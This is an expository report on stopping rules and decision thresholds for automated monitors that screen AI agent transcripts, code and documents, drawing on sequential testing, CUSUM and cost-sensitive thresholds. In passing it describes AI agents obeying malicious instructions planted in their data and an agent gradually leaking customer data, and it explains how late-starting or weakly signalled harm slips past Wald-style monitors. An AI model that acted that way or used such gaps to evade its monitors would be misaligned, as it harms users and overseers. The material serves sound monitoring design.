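# When an Automated Monitor Should Stop: Stopping Rules for Screening Transcripts, Code and Documents

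## What it means for a monitor to stop

An automated monitor reads material and scores or flags it for a stated problem. The material may be the transcript of an AI agent at work, a program's source code, a chatbot's answers or the documents in a lawsuit. An item is the unit the monitor judges as a whole, such as one transcript or one document. A monitor also needs a stopping rule, which sets in advance when reading ends and what the reviewer then concludes.

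It is hard to judge when to stop, partly because there can be too much text for people to read in full. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that test runs of AI agents can take 100 million to 1 billion tokens (word fragments) per task. The other difficulty is that problems can be rare. When a problem is common, a reader finds many cases quickly and then notices new ones becoming less frequent. But when one item in ten thousand is bad, a collection with bad items looks the same as one without them for a very long time.

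If 100 of a company's 1,000,000 transcripts are bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random, without error, will miss all 100 about 90% of the time. The reviewer therefore learns almost nothing from a clean result. A random sample of 30,000 would miss all 100 only about 5% of the time, so a clean result would give the reviewer grounds to doubt that there are as many as 100. There could still be 20, since a sample of that size would miss all 20 more than half the time.

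Where the reviewer has looked also matters. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) gives a formula for how far a run of irrelevant documents should lower the belief that a relevant one exists. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a relevant document exists, then reads ten documents, each of which would have had a 30% chance of being relevant if anything relevant existed. If all ten are irrelevant, the probability drops below 3%. If the chance had been 2% for each document, the probability would drop only to about 45%. A reviewer can draw a conclusion from finding nothing only if they can state how much of the likely ground the search covered and how likely they were to notice a bad item there.

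### Four situations

What a reviewer commits to by stopping depends on the material and on the purpose of reading it.

A monitor may read a single transcript while a language model is still writing it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested this on conversations in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers from a large language model (LLM). After each turn a second model, Llama Guard, scored how safe the conversation looked so far, and the monitor raised an alarm at the first score below a set threshold. Such a monitor stops early only when it raises an alarm, after which the system may halt the answer, pass the transcript to a stronger monitor or call in a person. The monitor clears a transcript, or judges it good, only if the transcript reaches its end without an alarm, because a conversation that looks harmless at the third turn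 can go wrong at the fourth. A false alarm interrupts a user for no reason, while Schirmer and colleagues point out that a missed alarm leaves people with a false sense of security.

A patent examiner starts with a finite pool of documents, already collected and ranked with the most promising first, and searches it for prior art, meaning earlier published work that would defeat the application. If the examiner finds one such document, they stop and reject the application, which Fletcher and Stevenson call stopping on discovery. If nothing turns up, the examiner eventually decides that the next document is too unlikely to matter to be worth the time, and grants the patent. This is stopping on exhaustion, and the documents left unread could still contain prior art.

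Stopping can imply a different claim about the same pool, depending on the purpose of the review. A litigant who must hand over relevant documents to the other side cannot stop at the first one, because by stopping the litigant claims to have found a large enough share of all the relevant documents. In a medical review, each new study shifts an estimate of how well a treatment or test works, and usually no single study decides the question.

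Sampling suits a reviewer who wants to know about a whole population without reading most of it. Mohl and colleagues wanted to know whether benchmarks, the sets of tasks on which developers test AI agents, had flaws such as answers left in the test environment. They calculated that about 75 transcripts read by people, or about 120 read by an automated scanner, are enough to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more, provided that none is found to be flawed. The calculation assumes that people catch 80% of the flawed transcripts they read and the scanner 50%, and that someone checks each apparent flaw before it counts. A reviewer who stops at that point has a limit on the flaw rate but can't conclude that any particular unread transcript is free of flaws. A true flaw rate of 2% would often produce the same clean sample. Mohl and colleagues consider it practically impossible to rule out very low rates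 because the sample would have to be so large.

Source code remains available after a scan, so a reviewer can run the same monitor over it as often as the budget allows. Suppose a language-model scanner reports two security flaws on its first pass over a program, one new flaw on its second and none on its third. A reviewer who stops there is judging that a fourth pass would probably not find enough to justify running it. This is a much weaker judgment than that the code is safe, because the scanner may miss the same flaws on every pass.

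The closest figures Mohl and colleagues give for how much repeated passes agree come from transcripts rather than code. Several runs of one scanner agreed at 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Two scanners built on different models, looking for another type of flaw, agreed at only 0.18. Mohl and colleagues did not test repeat runs rigorously, so the first figure is rough. It still suggests that a second pass can find something new, but also that a flaw missed once has a fair chance of being missed again.

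### The error measures, on one million transcripts

The company with 1,000,000 transcripts can serve to define the terms. Prevalence is the share of items that really have the problem, in this case 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. The company now runs a monitor over the whole collection. The monitor's sensitivity, the share of bad items that it flags when it reads them, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of good items that it leaves unflagged, is 0.99. Both figures sound respectable, and they produce these counts:

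| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad transcripts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good transcripts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged items that have the problem, is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, the company pays for about 840 hours of reading to find 90 bad transcripts.

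The monitor is still useful. Before the scan, a transcript picked at random had one chance in 10,000 of being bad. After it, a flagged transcript has about one chance in 112, and an unflagged one about one in 99,000. At this prevalence a flag is a reason to look at a transcript, but a company that treated every flag as proof would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

Precision is low mainly because the monitor flags 1% of good transcripts, and there are so many good transcripts. Raising sensitivity to 1.00 would add ten true flags and lift precision only to about 1%. Raising specificity from 0.99 to 0.999 would cut the false flags to about 1,000 and lift precision to about 8%. Prevalence matters just as much. If 10,000 of the million transcripts were bad instead of 100, the original monitor would reach a precision of about 48%. Precision measured on a test set full of bad examples is therefore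 a poor guide to precision in use.

Real monitors can be much less accurate than the invented one. One scanner that Mohl and colleagues tested looked for tool failures, where an agent fails a task because the software around it is broken. They estimated its sensitivity at 0.74, its specificity at 0.89 and its precision at 0.16. The sensitivity estimate is based on only ten confirmed cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00. To find enough bad transcripts, they oversampled flagged ones for checking, then reweighted the results to estimate rates for the full set. If the same sensitivity and specificity held for the company's million transcripts, the scanner would produce 74 true flags and about 110,000 false ones, so roughly one flag in 1,500 would be right.

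Some authors use "recall" and "sensitivity" interchangeably. Here, sensitivity describes a single reader, human or machine, while recall is the share of all relevant items that the whole review has found by the time it stops. If people check all 10,089 flags and recognise every bad transcript among them, the review finds 90 of 100, and its recall is 0.90. If they recognise only 80% of the bad transcripts they check, recall falls to 0.72. If they also check the flags in no particular order and stop halfway, it falls to about 0.36. The monitor's sensitivity is 0.90 in all three cases, so a company that reports that figure as the review's recall may be claiming more than twice what the review found.

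### From projectile tests to transcripts

Rules that let early results decide when to stop come from industrial inspection. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes the double sampling of H. F. Dodge and H. G. Romig as a precursor. In 1929 they were looking for a way to tell good batches of products from bad ones. An inspector took a first sample from a batch and drew a second only if the first was inconclusive. Walter Bartky extended the scheme to many stages in 1943.

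Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reproduces the economist's account of how the general theory began. During the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard statistical advice was to fix the number of firings beforehand, say 1,000, and to call the first design superior if it won more than 53% of them and inferior if it won fewer than 47%. A Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, objected that this could be wasteful, because an experienced ordnance officer would often see long before the end that one design was plainly better. Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, colleagues in a government statistics group at Columbia University, could not solve the problem and took it to the mathematician Abraham Wald.

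Wald set out a theory of sequential testing in a report of September 1943 and published it in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). After each observation, the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or takes one more observation. The number of observations is not fixed in advance, and testing stops once the evidence crosses either of two boundaries. A related method, change-point detection, goes back to a 1954 paper by Page. The observer watches a process that begins normally and tries to notice quickly when it shifts, without raising too many false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies change-point detection to streams of model output. The alarms in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) use a classical form of it, the cumulative sum (CUSUM).

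Document review poses a different problem because the reviewer must judge how many relevant documents remain in a finite, ranked pool. In technology-assisted review, people label some documents, a program learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the cycle repeats. Documents near the top of the ranking therefore differ greatly from those near the bottom. Lawyers are major users, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) also lists requests for government documents and systematic reviews in medicine as uses. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) describes the task as predicting when a reviewer has read enough to reach a target recall, with as little reading as possible.

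Research on language-model monitoring has returned to Wald's question under harder conditions. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) use the scores that a second model gives each step of an agent's work to test the hypothesis that the agent will succeed. Their monitor flags the run as soon as the evidence against success crosses a threshold, and accepts it if the run ends first. Unlike the independent observations in Coleman's version of the projectile problem, an agent's scores generally depend on one another, and the number of steps is not known beforehand. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore use labelled past runs to set a threshold that holds over a run of any length. Their method takes the scores as given, whereas *Learn then Bet* (2026) trains the monitor for the decision to intervene, using one set of past runs both to learn the signal and to bound its errors.

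## Turning the costs of errors into a threshold

A monitor can flag a good item or clear a bad one, and the simplest threshold weighs the cost of one mistake against the cost of the other. Call the cost of flagging a good item C_false, the cost of clearing a bad one C_miss, and the probability that the item is bad p. Flagging is a mistake only if the item is good, so it costs (1 − p) × C_false on average. Clearing costs p × C_miss on average. Flagging is the cheaper choice whenever

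p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is a probability of 0.5. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats a missed cyberattack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so an analyst should look at any alert with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being an attack. Machine-learning researchers usually credit this rule to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). *The threshold model revisited* describes a medical version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor treats a patient once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating are equally good.

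Suppose the company with 1,000,000 transcripts pays $50 for each check and loses $1,000,000 for each bad transcript it misses. The threshold is then 50 / 1,000,050, which is about 0.00005, or one in 20,000. This assumes that a check always recognises a bad transcript and prevents the whole loss. If checkers recognised only 80% of bad transcripts, the threshold would rise to about 0.00006.

Since 100 of the million transcripts are bad, the chance that a random one is bad is twice the threshold. Without a monitor, the company should therefore check every transcript, spending $50 million to avoid losses of $100 million. With a monitor that has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, a flagged transcript has about one chance in 112 of being bad, so clearing it unread would cost about $8,900 on average. Clearing an unflagged one would cost about $10 on average, which is less than the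 $50 a check costs. The company should therefore check the 10,089 flagged transcripts and clear the rest. It would spend about $500,000 on checks and lose $10 million on the ten bad transcripts the monitor missed, for a total nearly $40 million lower than the cost of checking everything.

The company would reach the same conclusion if a miss cost anything between about $5,600 and just under $5 million, because the monitor sorts transcripts into only two groups and their risks are far apart. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) reports a similar tolerance in a system that uses incoming data to decide when to call a language model. When the price of a call varied randomly by about 30%, the loss was below 5%. However, that test covered fluctuations around a known price, and a company that is wrong about the cost of a miss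 by a factor of 100 could still choose badly.

Errors can also be more serious for some items than for others, in which case *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) recommends a separate threshold for each item. A transcript in which an agent could move money may need a lower threshold than one in which the agent only answered questions.

### What the rule asks of a monitor's scores

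The rule needs a probability, and a monitor's score may not be one. A monitor is calibrated if 20% of the items it scores at 0.2 are bad, and likewise for every other score. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds give no assurance about error rates when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. At a threshold of 0.00005, the monitor's scores must be accurate enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 1 in 100,000.

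Some monitors cannot output probabilities this small. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, coded Texas police crash reports using a model called Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Jev gives these probabilities to two decimal places, and its lowest value is higher than the real frequency of several of the rare factors they were looking for. If a monitor never scores below 0.01, every score is at least 200 times the company's threshold, so the company would check everything.

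A model's probabilities may also be inaccurate. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all of them overconfident. Among the five that Hu ranked, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.127 to 0.368. Fitting one correction per model cut the gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6, and Rafe and Das achieved a 3.3-fold reduction with human labels. Even very accurate probabilities may not be accurate enough for this threshold. Fletcher and Stevenson report an average error of 0.0004 for the relevance probabilities in their patent experiment, which is eight times the company's threshold.

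The company can partly get around this by converting its threshold to a score on a test set where harmful items are more common. About half of Hu's test items are harmful, as is common in test sets. A calibrated score of 0.5 on such a set means that the evidence favours neither answer, so the same evidence would leave the probability at 1 in 10,000 in the company's collection. The company's threshold corresponds to a test-set score of about 0.33, which even a coarse monitor can output. For this conversion to work, the company has to know the prevalence, and the bad transcripts in its collection have to resemble those in the test set.

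A well-calibrated monitor can also be useless. One that scored every transcript at 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated for this company but could not tell any two transcripts apart. Messoudi and Mansar (2026) report a milder case in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*. They trained a small model further on labelled examples, which on one dataset tripled its calibration error, from 0.051 to 0.16, but made it much better at ranking relevant documents above irrelevant ones.

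### Deciding whether to read more

The cost ratio determines what to do with an item on present evidence. It does not determine whether to gather more evidence first, which is the question Fletcher and Stevenson take up. In their patent example, an adviser reads a ranked pool of documents and then tells an inventor to abandon an application or file it. The result depends on whether prior art exists:

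| | Prior art exists | No prior art exists |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | +B (saved fees and litigation) | −L_r (lost patent protection) |
| File | −L_g (wasted fees, rejection, legal exposure) | +G (patent granted) |

Let b be the adviser's belief, as a probability, that prior art exists. Abandoning has the higher expected payoff when b exceeds an action threshold:

q* = (G + L_r) / (B + L_g + G + L_r)

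This is the cost-ratio rule with B + L_g in place of C_miss and G + L_r in place of C_false. B + L_g takes the place of C_miss because it is the difference in value between the right and the wrong decision when prior art exists.

Fletcher and Stevenson then ask how much better the adviser would do, on average, if they learned the truth before deciding. This is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). When b is below the action threshold, the adviser intends to file. Learning the truth would change that plan with probability b, and the change would be worth B + L_g. When b is above the threshold, learning the truth would change the plan with probability 1 − b, and the change would be worth G + L_r. EVPI is therefore the smaller of b × (B + L_g) and (1 − b) × (G + L_r). It is largest at the action threshold, where the adviser's two options have equal expected value.

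Each irrelevant document lowers the belief. If p_k is the probability that document k is relevant given that prior art exists, and b_0 is the starting belief, then after d irrelevant documents

b_d = b_0 × M / (b_0 × M + 1 − b_0), where M = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_d)

M is the probability of finding nothing in those documents even though prior art exists. Fletcher and Stevenson start from b_0 = 0.5, and a single relevant document raises the belief to 1. In their medical example, reviewers decide whether to adopt a diagnostic test, and the belief changes gradually as each usable study enters a combined statistical estimate of the test's accuracy.

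The last ingredient is ρ (rho), the probability that the next document supplies evidence that bears on the decision. In the patent case, ρ is b × p, because prior art must exist and the next document must contain it. If c is the cost of reading a document, the adviser continues as long as

ρ × EVPI > c

Fletcher and Stevenson test three versions of this rule. Greedy applies it to the next document alone. Smooth replaces ρ with its average over the next K documents, so one unpromising document does not end the search. Batch uses the same test as Smooth, but the adviser must read all K documents before reconsidering.

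### The patent and medical experiments

For the patent experiment, Fletcher and Stevenson used 500 applications with known prior art and 500 simulated ones without any. The medical experiment covered 68 questions about diagnostic tests, and the right decision was to adopt a test if its sensitivity exceeded 75%. In both experiments, they scaled the payoffs so that B, G, L_g and L_r summed to 1. Net utility is the payoff of the final decision minus 0.001 for each document read in the patent experiment, or 0.0001 in the medical one. The table shows the results for q* = 0.8, where the reader needs strong evidence before abandoning an application or adopting a test.

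| Rule | Patents: net utility | Documents read | Right decisions | Medical: net utility | Documents read | Right decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Greedy | 0.225 | 3.4 | 89.1% | 0.188 | 462 | 89.7% |
| Smooth | 0.225 | 3.3 | 88.9% | 0.186 | 366 | 88.2% |
| Batch | 0.224 | 3.9 | 89.1% | 0.223 | 465 | 94.1% |
| Fixed budget | 0.142 | 100 | 95.8% | 0.210 | 184 | 86.8% |
| GRLStop | 0.208 | 31 | 94.6% | −0.312 | 6,012 | 100% |
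| Knee | −1.372 | 1,621 | 99.5% | 0.114 | 1,586 | 95.6% |
| QBCB | −1.898 | 2,148 | 100% | 0.170 | 453 | 80.5% |

The last three rules are based on recall or on the point where new finds tail off, and do not factor in the cost of reading. In the patent test, QBCB led to the correct decision every time but still came last, because it required reading over 2,000 documents per application. Greedy found under 8% of the relevant documents, but one relevant document is enough to justify abandoning an application.

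These rankings depend heavily on the price of reading. At q* = 0.8, B + L_g is 0.2 on the scaled payoffs. If that 0.2 were worth $1,000,000, reading one document would cost $5,000 in the patent test and $500 in the medical test, the latter corresponding to the lowest price Fletcher and Stevenson tried. The patent result is therefore weak evidence against thorough reading where a document costs a few dollars and a miss costs a million. The comparison with a fixed budget is also lopsided for patents, because the smallest budget they allowed was 100 documents and they did not test simply reading the first five.

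In the medical test, a fixed budget sometimes did best. At q* = 0.2, where weak evidence is enough to adopt a test, reading 100 documents scored 0.236, compared with 0.196 for Batch. Batch was right more often (94.1% against 86.8%), but it read 557 documents.

### Where the rule stops too early

Fletcher and Stevenson base their rule on the claim that one more document can never be worth more than ρ × EVPI. This claim is wrong in the patent case. The argument below is this report's own, derived from their definitions.

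Suppose b is below the action threshold, so the adviser would file if reading stopped now. The next document is relevant with probability b × p. If it is relevant, the adviser abandons the application instead and gains B + L_g. If it is irrelevant, the belief falls further and the adviser files as before, so reading it gains nothing. The document is therefore worth b × p × (B + L_g). EVPI here is b × (B + L_g), so ρ × EVPI is b × b × p × (B + L_g). This is too small by a factor of 1/b because it counts the chance that prior art exists twice, once in ρ and once in EVPI.

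Suppose b is 0.01, p is 0.02, B + L_g is $1,000,000 and G + L_r is $50,000. The action threshold is about 0.048, which is above b, so the adviser would file. The next document has a 1 in 5,000 chance (ρ) of being relevant and would be worth $1,000,000 if it were, so its expected value is $200. EVPI is $10,000, so ρ × EVPI is $2. If reading a document costs $5, the adviser would stop under Fletcher and Stevenson's rule but read on under the direct calculation. Replacing ρ with p corrects the rule for beliefs below the action threshold.

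The bound can still hold in the medical case, where ρ is the probability that a document contains usable data. If that probability does not depend on whether the diagnostic test is accurate, finding a usable study does not by itself change the belief. The study's figures cannot be worth more than knowing the truth, so the document cannot be worth more than ρ × EVPI.

The error is modest at the start of the patent experiment, where b is 0.5 and the factor is 2, but it grows with every irrelevant document. A corrected Greedy would have read further at q* = 0.8. It might not have scored higher, since GRLStop read 31 documents per application and made more correct decisions, but still had a lower net utility at that setting. The error is more serious for a monitor looking for something rare, because a reviewer who starts with a belief of 1 in 1,000 would value the next document at a thousandth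 of its real worth.

### What looking one step ahead misses

Correcting the value of the next document does not help when no single document can change the decision. With the same payoffs but b at 0.10, the adviser would abandon the application. Each of the next three documents has a 30% chance of being relevant if prior art exists. One irrelevant document lowers the belief to 0.072 and a second to 0.052, and the adviser would still abandon in both cases. A third lowers it to 0.037, and the adviser would file. The first document is worth nothing on its own, so an adviser who looks one document ahead stops at once, even though reading all three is worth about $10,700 on average and costs $15.

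Fletcher and Stevenson's rule avoids this problem. It uses the value of perfect information in place of the value of the first document alone, so it gives that document a value of 0.03 × $45,000, or $1,350. This approximation keeps the adviser reading here, though it makes the adviser stop too early when belief is low.

Decision analysts call a one-step calculation myopic. They rely on it because valuing every possible sequence of observations is intractable, according to Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*. The general reason it can fail, according to *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), is that a decision-maker may need several observations before changing course, so later observations can be worth more than the first.

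A first step can also be worth taking solely because it shows where to look next. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which one of three options will succeed and each trial costs 1/5. Trying one blindly gains 1/6 on average, which is less than it costs. A diagnostic step, also at 1/5, gains nothing directly but reveals which option will succeed, and trying that one gains 1/2. The two steps together cost 2/5 and leave a net gain of 1/10, but a rule that looks only one step ahead never starts. A reviewer could use an agent's activity log in the same way, if the log contained no violation but helped the reviewer identify the transcript that did.

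Looking one step ahead is enough in the common case where one find is decisive, the belief is below the action threshold, and each document is less promising than the one before. Every irrelevant document then lowers both b and p, so once the next document is not worth screening, no later one will be. This assumes that the ranking is sound and the probabilities are right.

### When an organisation cannot price an error

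Some organisations that cannot or will not put a figure on the harm of a miss may still be able to say at what risk they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* says an analyst needs only a reasonable range of such thresholds, though this shortcut relies on simplifying assumptions. An institution with an established cutoff can use it to work out the implied ratio of costs, as *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) proposes for the probability that a borrower defaults. Under the simple rule, a 5% cutoff implies that a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm.

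Working backwards can mislead because the old cutoff may be a habit nobody ever justified. Asking people directly also becomes less reliable when the risks are tiny. Most people can probably say whether they would act on a 20% risk, but few could say whether they would act at 1 in 20,000 and not at 1 in 50,000.

The main alternative to assigning costs to errors is to cap them. A cap on misses, such as a recall target in document review, suits an organisation with a duty to catch a certain kind of problem. Messoudi and Mansar studied a version that caps the share of bad items among those the monitor clears. They compared ways of setting a threshold on six datasets of prompts, agent transcripts and documents, with caps from 5% to 50%. When they treated scores as probabilities and cleared everything scored below the cap, the share of bad items exceeded the cap in 42% of the settings where they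 could measure it. They also tried Learn Then Test, which accepts a threshold only if held-out labelled items give strong statistical evidence that it meets the cap. Those thresholds broke the cap in 7.8% of settings. But at a cap of 5%, the method could certify a threshold for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. In the other 37, the monitor would have to flag everything.

Between 44% and 67% of the items in those datasets were bad or relevant. When bad items are rare, a cap on the share of cleared items that are bad can be meaningless. The company could clear all its transcripts unread and miss all 100 bad ones, yet only 0.01% of the cleared transcripts would be bad, well within a 5% cap. A cap on the share of bad items that the monitor misses avoids this problem. Schirmer and colleagues set such a cap for a monitor of mathematical reasoning and found that a low limit on misses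 brought a high rate of false alarms. A cap on misses doesn't limit what the organisation spends, because a monitor that flags everything always satisfies it.

A cap on false alarms protects users from needless interruptions and reviewers from more flags than they can read, but meeting it does not ensure that the monitor catches anything. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) aims to catch as many bad items as possible while keeping false alarms within the cap. Gao also gives an alternative that assigns costs to errors, but uses the cap because the experiments did not measure the costs of false reviews and blocks. In one experiment, monitors read a language model's internal activity to predict whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in its data. Two monitors with thresholds set for a 10% cap raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of test cases, apparently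 because the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds. Another monitor was good at ranking bad runs above good ones, but caught none of the 38 bad cases at a 5% cap.

Any such cap also implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if nobody states it. Suppose the least suspicious item that the monitor flags under the cap has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. By checking it, the organisation treats a miss as at least 999 times as harmful as a false alarm. If bad items then become ten times rarer, the threshold and the false alarm rate stay the same, but the implied ratio rises to about 10,000. An organisation that prefers a cap should therefore work out this ratio, recalculate it when prevalence changes, and move the cap if nobody would defend the result.

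A fixed budget is the easiest limit to apply, and often the most realistic, because reviewers' time runs out whatever the costs of error are. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) notes that Elkan's threshold depends only on the costs, and adapts it to limited resources. A fixed budget beat Batch in the medical test, which suggests that a simple limit can work well. But a budget ignores what reviewers find, so they stop at the same point in a collection full of problems as in a clean one. Comparing the price of a check with the loss it would prevent can at least show whether the budget is too small. If the company could afford to check only 2,000 of its 10,089 flags, the next check would cost $50 and prevent an expected loss of about $8,900.

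The fourth approach addresses uncertainty about prevalence but still needs prices. A reviewer who does not know how common bad items are can assume the prevalence that would make the decision most costly, which is called a worst-case prior. This assumption is most justified when an adversary may be adding bad items, because past rates are then a poor guide to future ones. Taken literally, though, it is nearly useless for the company. The worst case is that every transcript is bad, so the company would have to check all of them unless its monitor missed fewer than 1 in 20,000.

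Planning for the worst case within a plausible range is more practical. With the company's monitor and prices, clearing unflagged transcripts is the right decision as long as fewer than about 1 in 2,000 transcripts are bad. If the company cannot rule out a higher rate, planning for the worst case means spending $50 million to check everything. A random sample of about 6,000 transcripts would cost $300,000 to check and, if none were bad, would make a rate that high implausible. Gao describes a related safeguard that requires the false alarm cap to hold in every group of tasks, not just on average. In the agent experiment, one monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of cases overall but on 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. Gao did not enforce the stricter cap because several groups had too few cases to set separate thresholds.

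## Stopping while a transcript or output is still being read

A monitor can wait for a language model to finish and then judge the whole output. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that either users then see harmful text before the system withdraws it, or every user waits while the monitor reads. A monitor that reads the text as it is generated avoids both problems, but it makes a new decision at every step, and each decision is another chance to raise a false alarm.

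If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step of a safe transcript, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. To keep the chance for the whole transcript at 1%, the monitor would have to limit the chance at each step to about 1 in 20,000. It would then catch only steps that are alarming on their own, because it would not combine the evidence from several mildly suspicious steps.

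Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, measured this effect on tests for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify text as written by a language model. Standard tests are designed for a fixed amount of text. When the researchers repeated these tests as unwatermarked text grew longer, the false alarm rate quickly rose far above its limit.

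### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test combines the evidence from every step so far into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable those steps are in an unsafe transcript as in a safe one. Suppose a simple detector flags 2% of the steps in safe transcripts and 20% of the steps in unsafe ones. A flag is ten times as likely in an unsafe transcript (0.20 / 0.02), and a clean step is about 0.816 times as likely (0.80 / 0.98). The monitor starts the ratio at 1 and multiplies it by 10 for each flagged step and by 0.816 for each clean one.

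Two error limits, α for false alarms and β for misses, determine the boundaries at which the monitor raises the alarm or clears the transcript. If α is 1% and β is 5%, the boundaries are:

upper boundary = (1 − β) / α = 0.95 / 0.01 = 95

lower boundary = β / (1 − α) = 0.05 / 0.99 ≈ 0.05

The upper boundary follows from the meaning of the ratio. Any series of steps that brings the ratio to 95 or higher is at least 95 times as likely in an unsafe transcript as in a safe one. If the monitor raises the alarm on 95% of unsafe transcripts, it raises it on at most 1% of safe ones. The same reasoning gives the lower boundary.

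If the first two steps are flagged, the ratio reaches 100 and the monitor raises the alarm. If the first fifteen are clean, the ratio falls to about 0.048 and the monitor clears the transcript. One flag cancels out about eleven clean steps. By Wald's approximations, the test takes about 14 steps on average for an unsafe transcript and 19 for a safe one. A test that fixed the number of steps in advance would need 37 to meet the same error limits.

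All this assumes that the steps are independent and that the detector's flag rates are right. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the evidence can drift in the wrong direction when the assumptions about the unsafe case are wrong. Suppose the detector flags only 5% of the steps in a new kind of attack. That is 2.5 times the rate in safe transcripts, but the ratio rises on average only when the detector flags more than about 8% of steps. The ratio would therefore tend to fall, and Wald's test would clear most of these attacks.

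### When harm begins late

*SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent starts by searching a database for customer records, which is reasonable, then gathers more and more data and sends it out. No single step is obviously malicious, but together the steps amount to a data leak.

Wald's test is unsafe when harm can start late, because it assumes that a bad transcript is bad from the first step. Suppose an agent behaves normally for 99 steps and the harm begins at step 100. There is a 74% chance that none of the first fifteen steps is flagged, in which case the test clears the transcript at step 15. The test clears nearly all such transcripts before the harm begins, so the 5% limit on misses no longer holds.

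Removing the lower boundary helps only a little. After 99 safe steps the ratio is typically about 1 in 4 million, and the monitor needs about 66 unsafe steps to raise it to 95.

CUSUM, a classical change-point method, allows for a late start. It adds up the logarithms of the step ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + log L_t), starting from W_0 = 0

L_t is the ratio for step t, here 10 or 0.816, and the monitor raises the alarm when the total, W_t, reaches a threshold. After ninety-nine quiet steps, the total is at or near zero instead of far below it, so evidence can build up as soon as the harm begins. A total of zero means only that no recent step has looked suspicious, so the monitor can't use CUSUM to clear a transcript and has to read to the end unless the alarm is raised.

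*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to conversations in which a user works towards a harmful answer over several turns. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds and subtracts the average for harmless conversations, so that only unusual risk accumulates. When the total is high but still below the threshold, the system runs a closer check. *SafeDream* cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that no method has a shorter detection delay than CUSUM at the same false alarm rate. The proof applies to independent observations whose behaviour before and after the change is known, and transcripts rarely meet these conditions.

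CUSUM can also estimate where a change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses it to find text that an attacker has added to the end of a prompt to get past a model's safeguards. The running total is based on how uncertain a language model is about each token. After an alarm, the last point where the total was reset to zero is the estimate of where the attacker's text starts. A person checking a long transcript could use the same estimate to decide where to start reading.

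A monitor doesn't need a definition of harm, either. The one in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* has none, and instead adds up how surprising an agent's behaviour is on several channels.

However, false alarms become more likely as the transcript gets longer, because the total can start climbing again from zero at any step. Two flags in a row occur somewhere in about 7.5% of safe transcripts with 200 steps, and each pair would raise an alarm at Wald's upper boundary of 95. The threshold therefore has to be higher, which makes detection slower.

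### E-processes and the 1/α threshold

A monitor can use an e-process to set a threshold that allows for any number of checks. One example of an e-process is the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a transcript is safe. The odds are fair if the claim is true, so the gambler cannot profit on average, however they bet and whenever they stop. An e-process is never negative and, if the transcript is safe, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping point.

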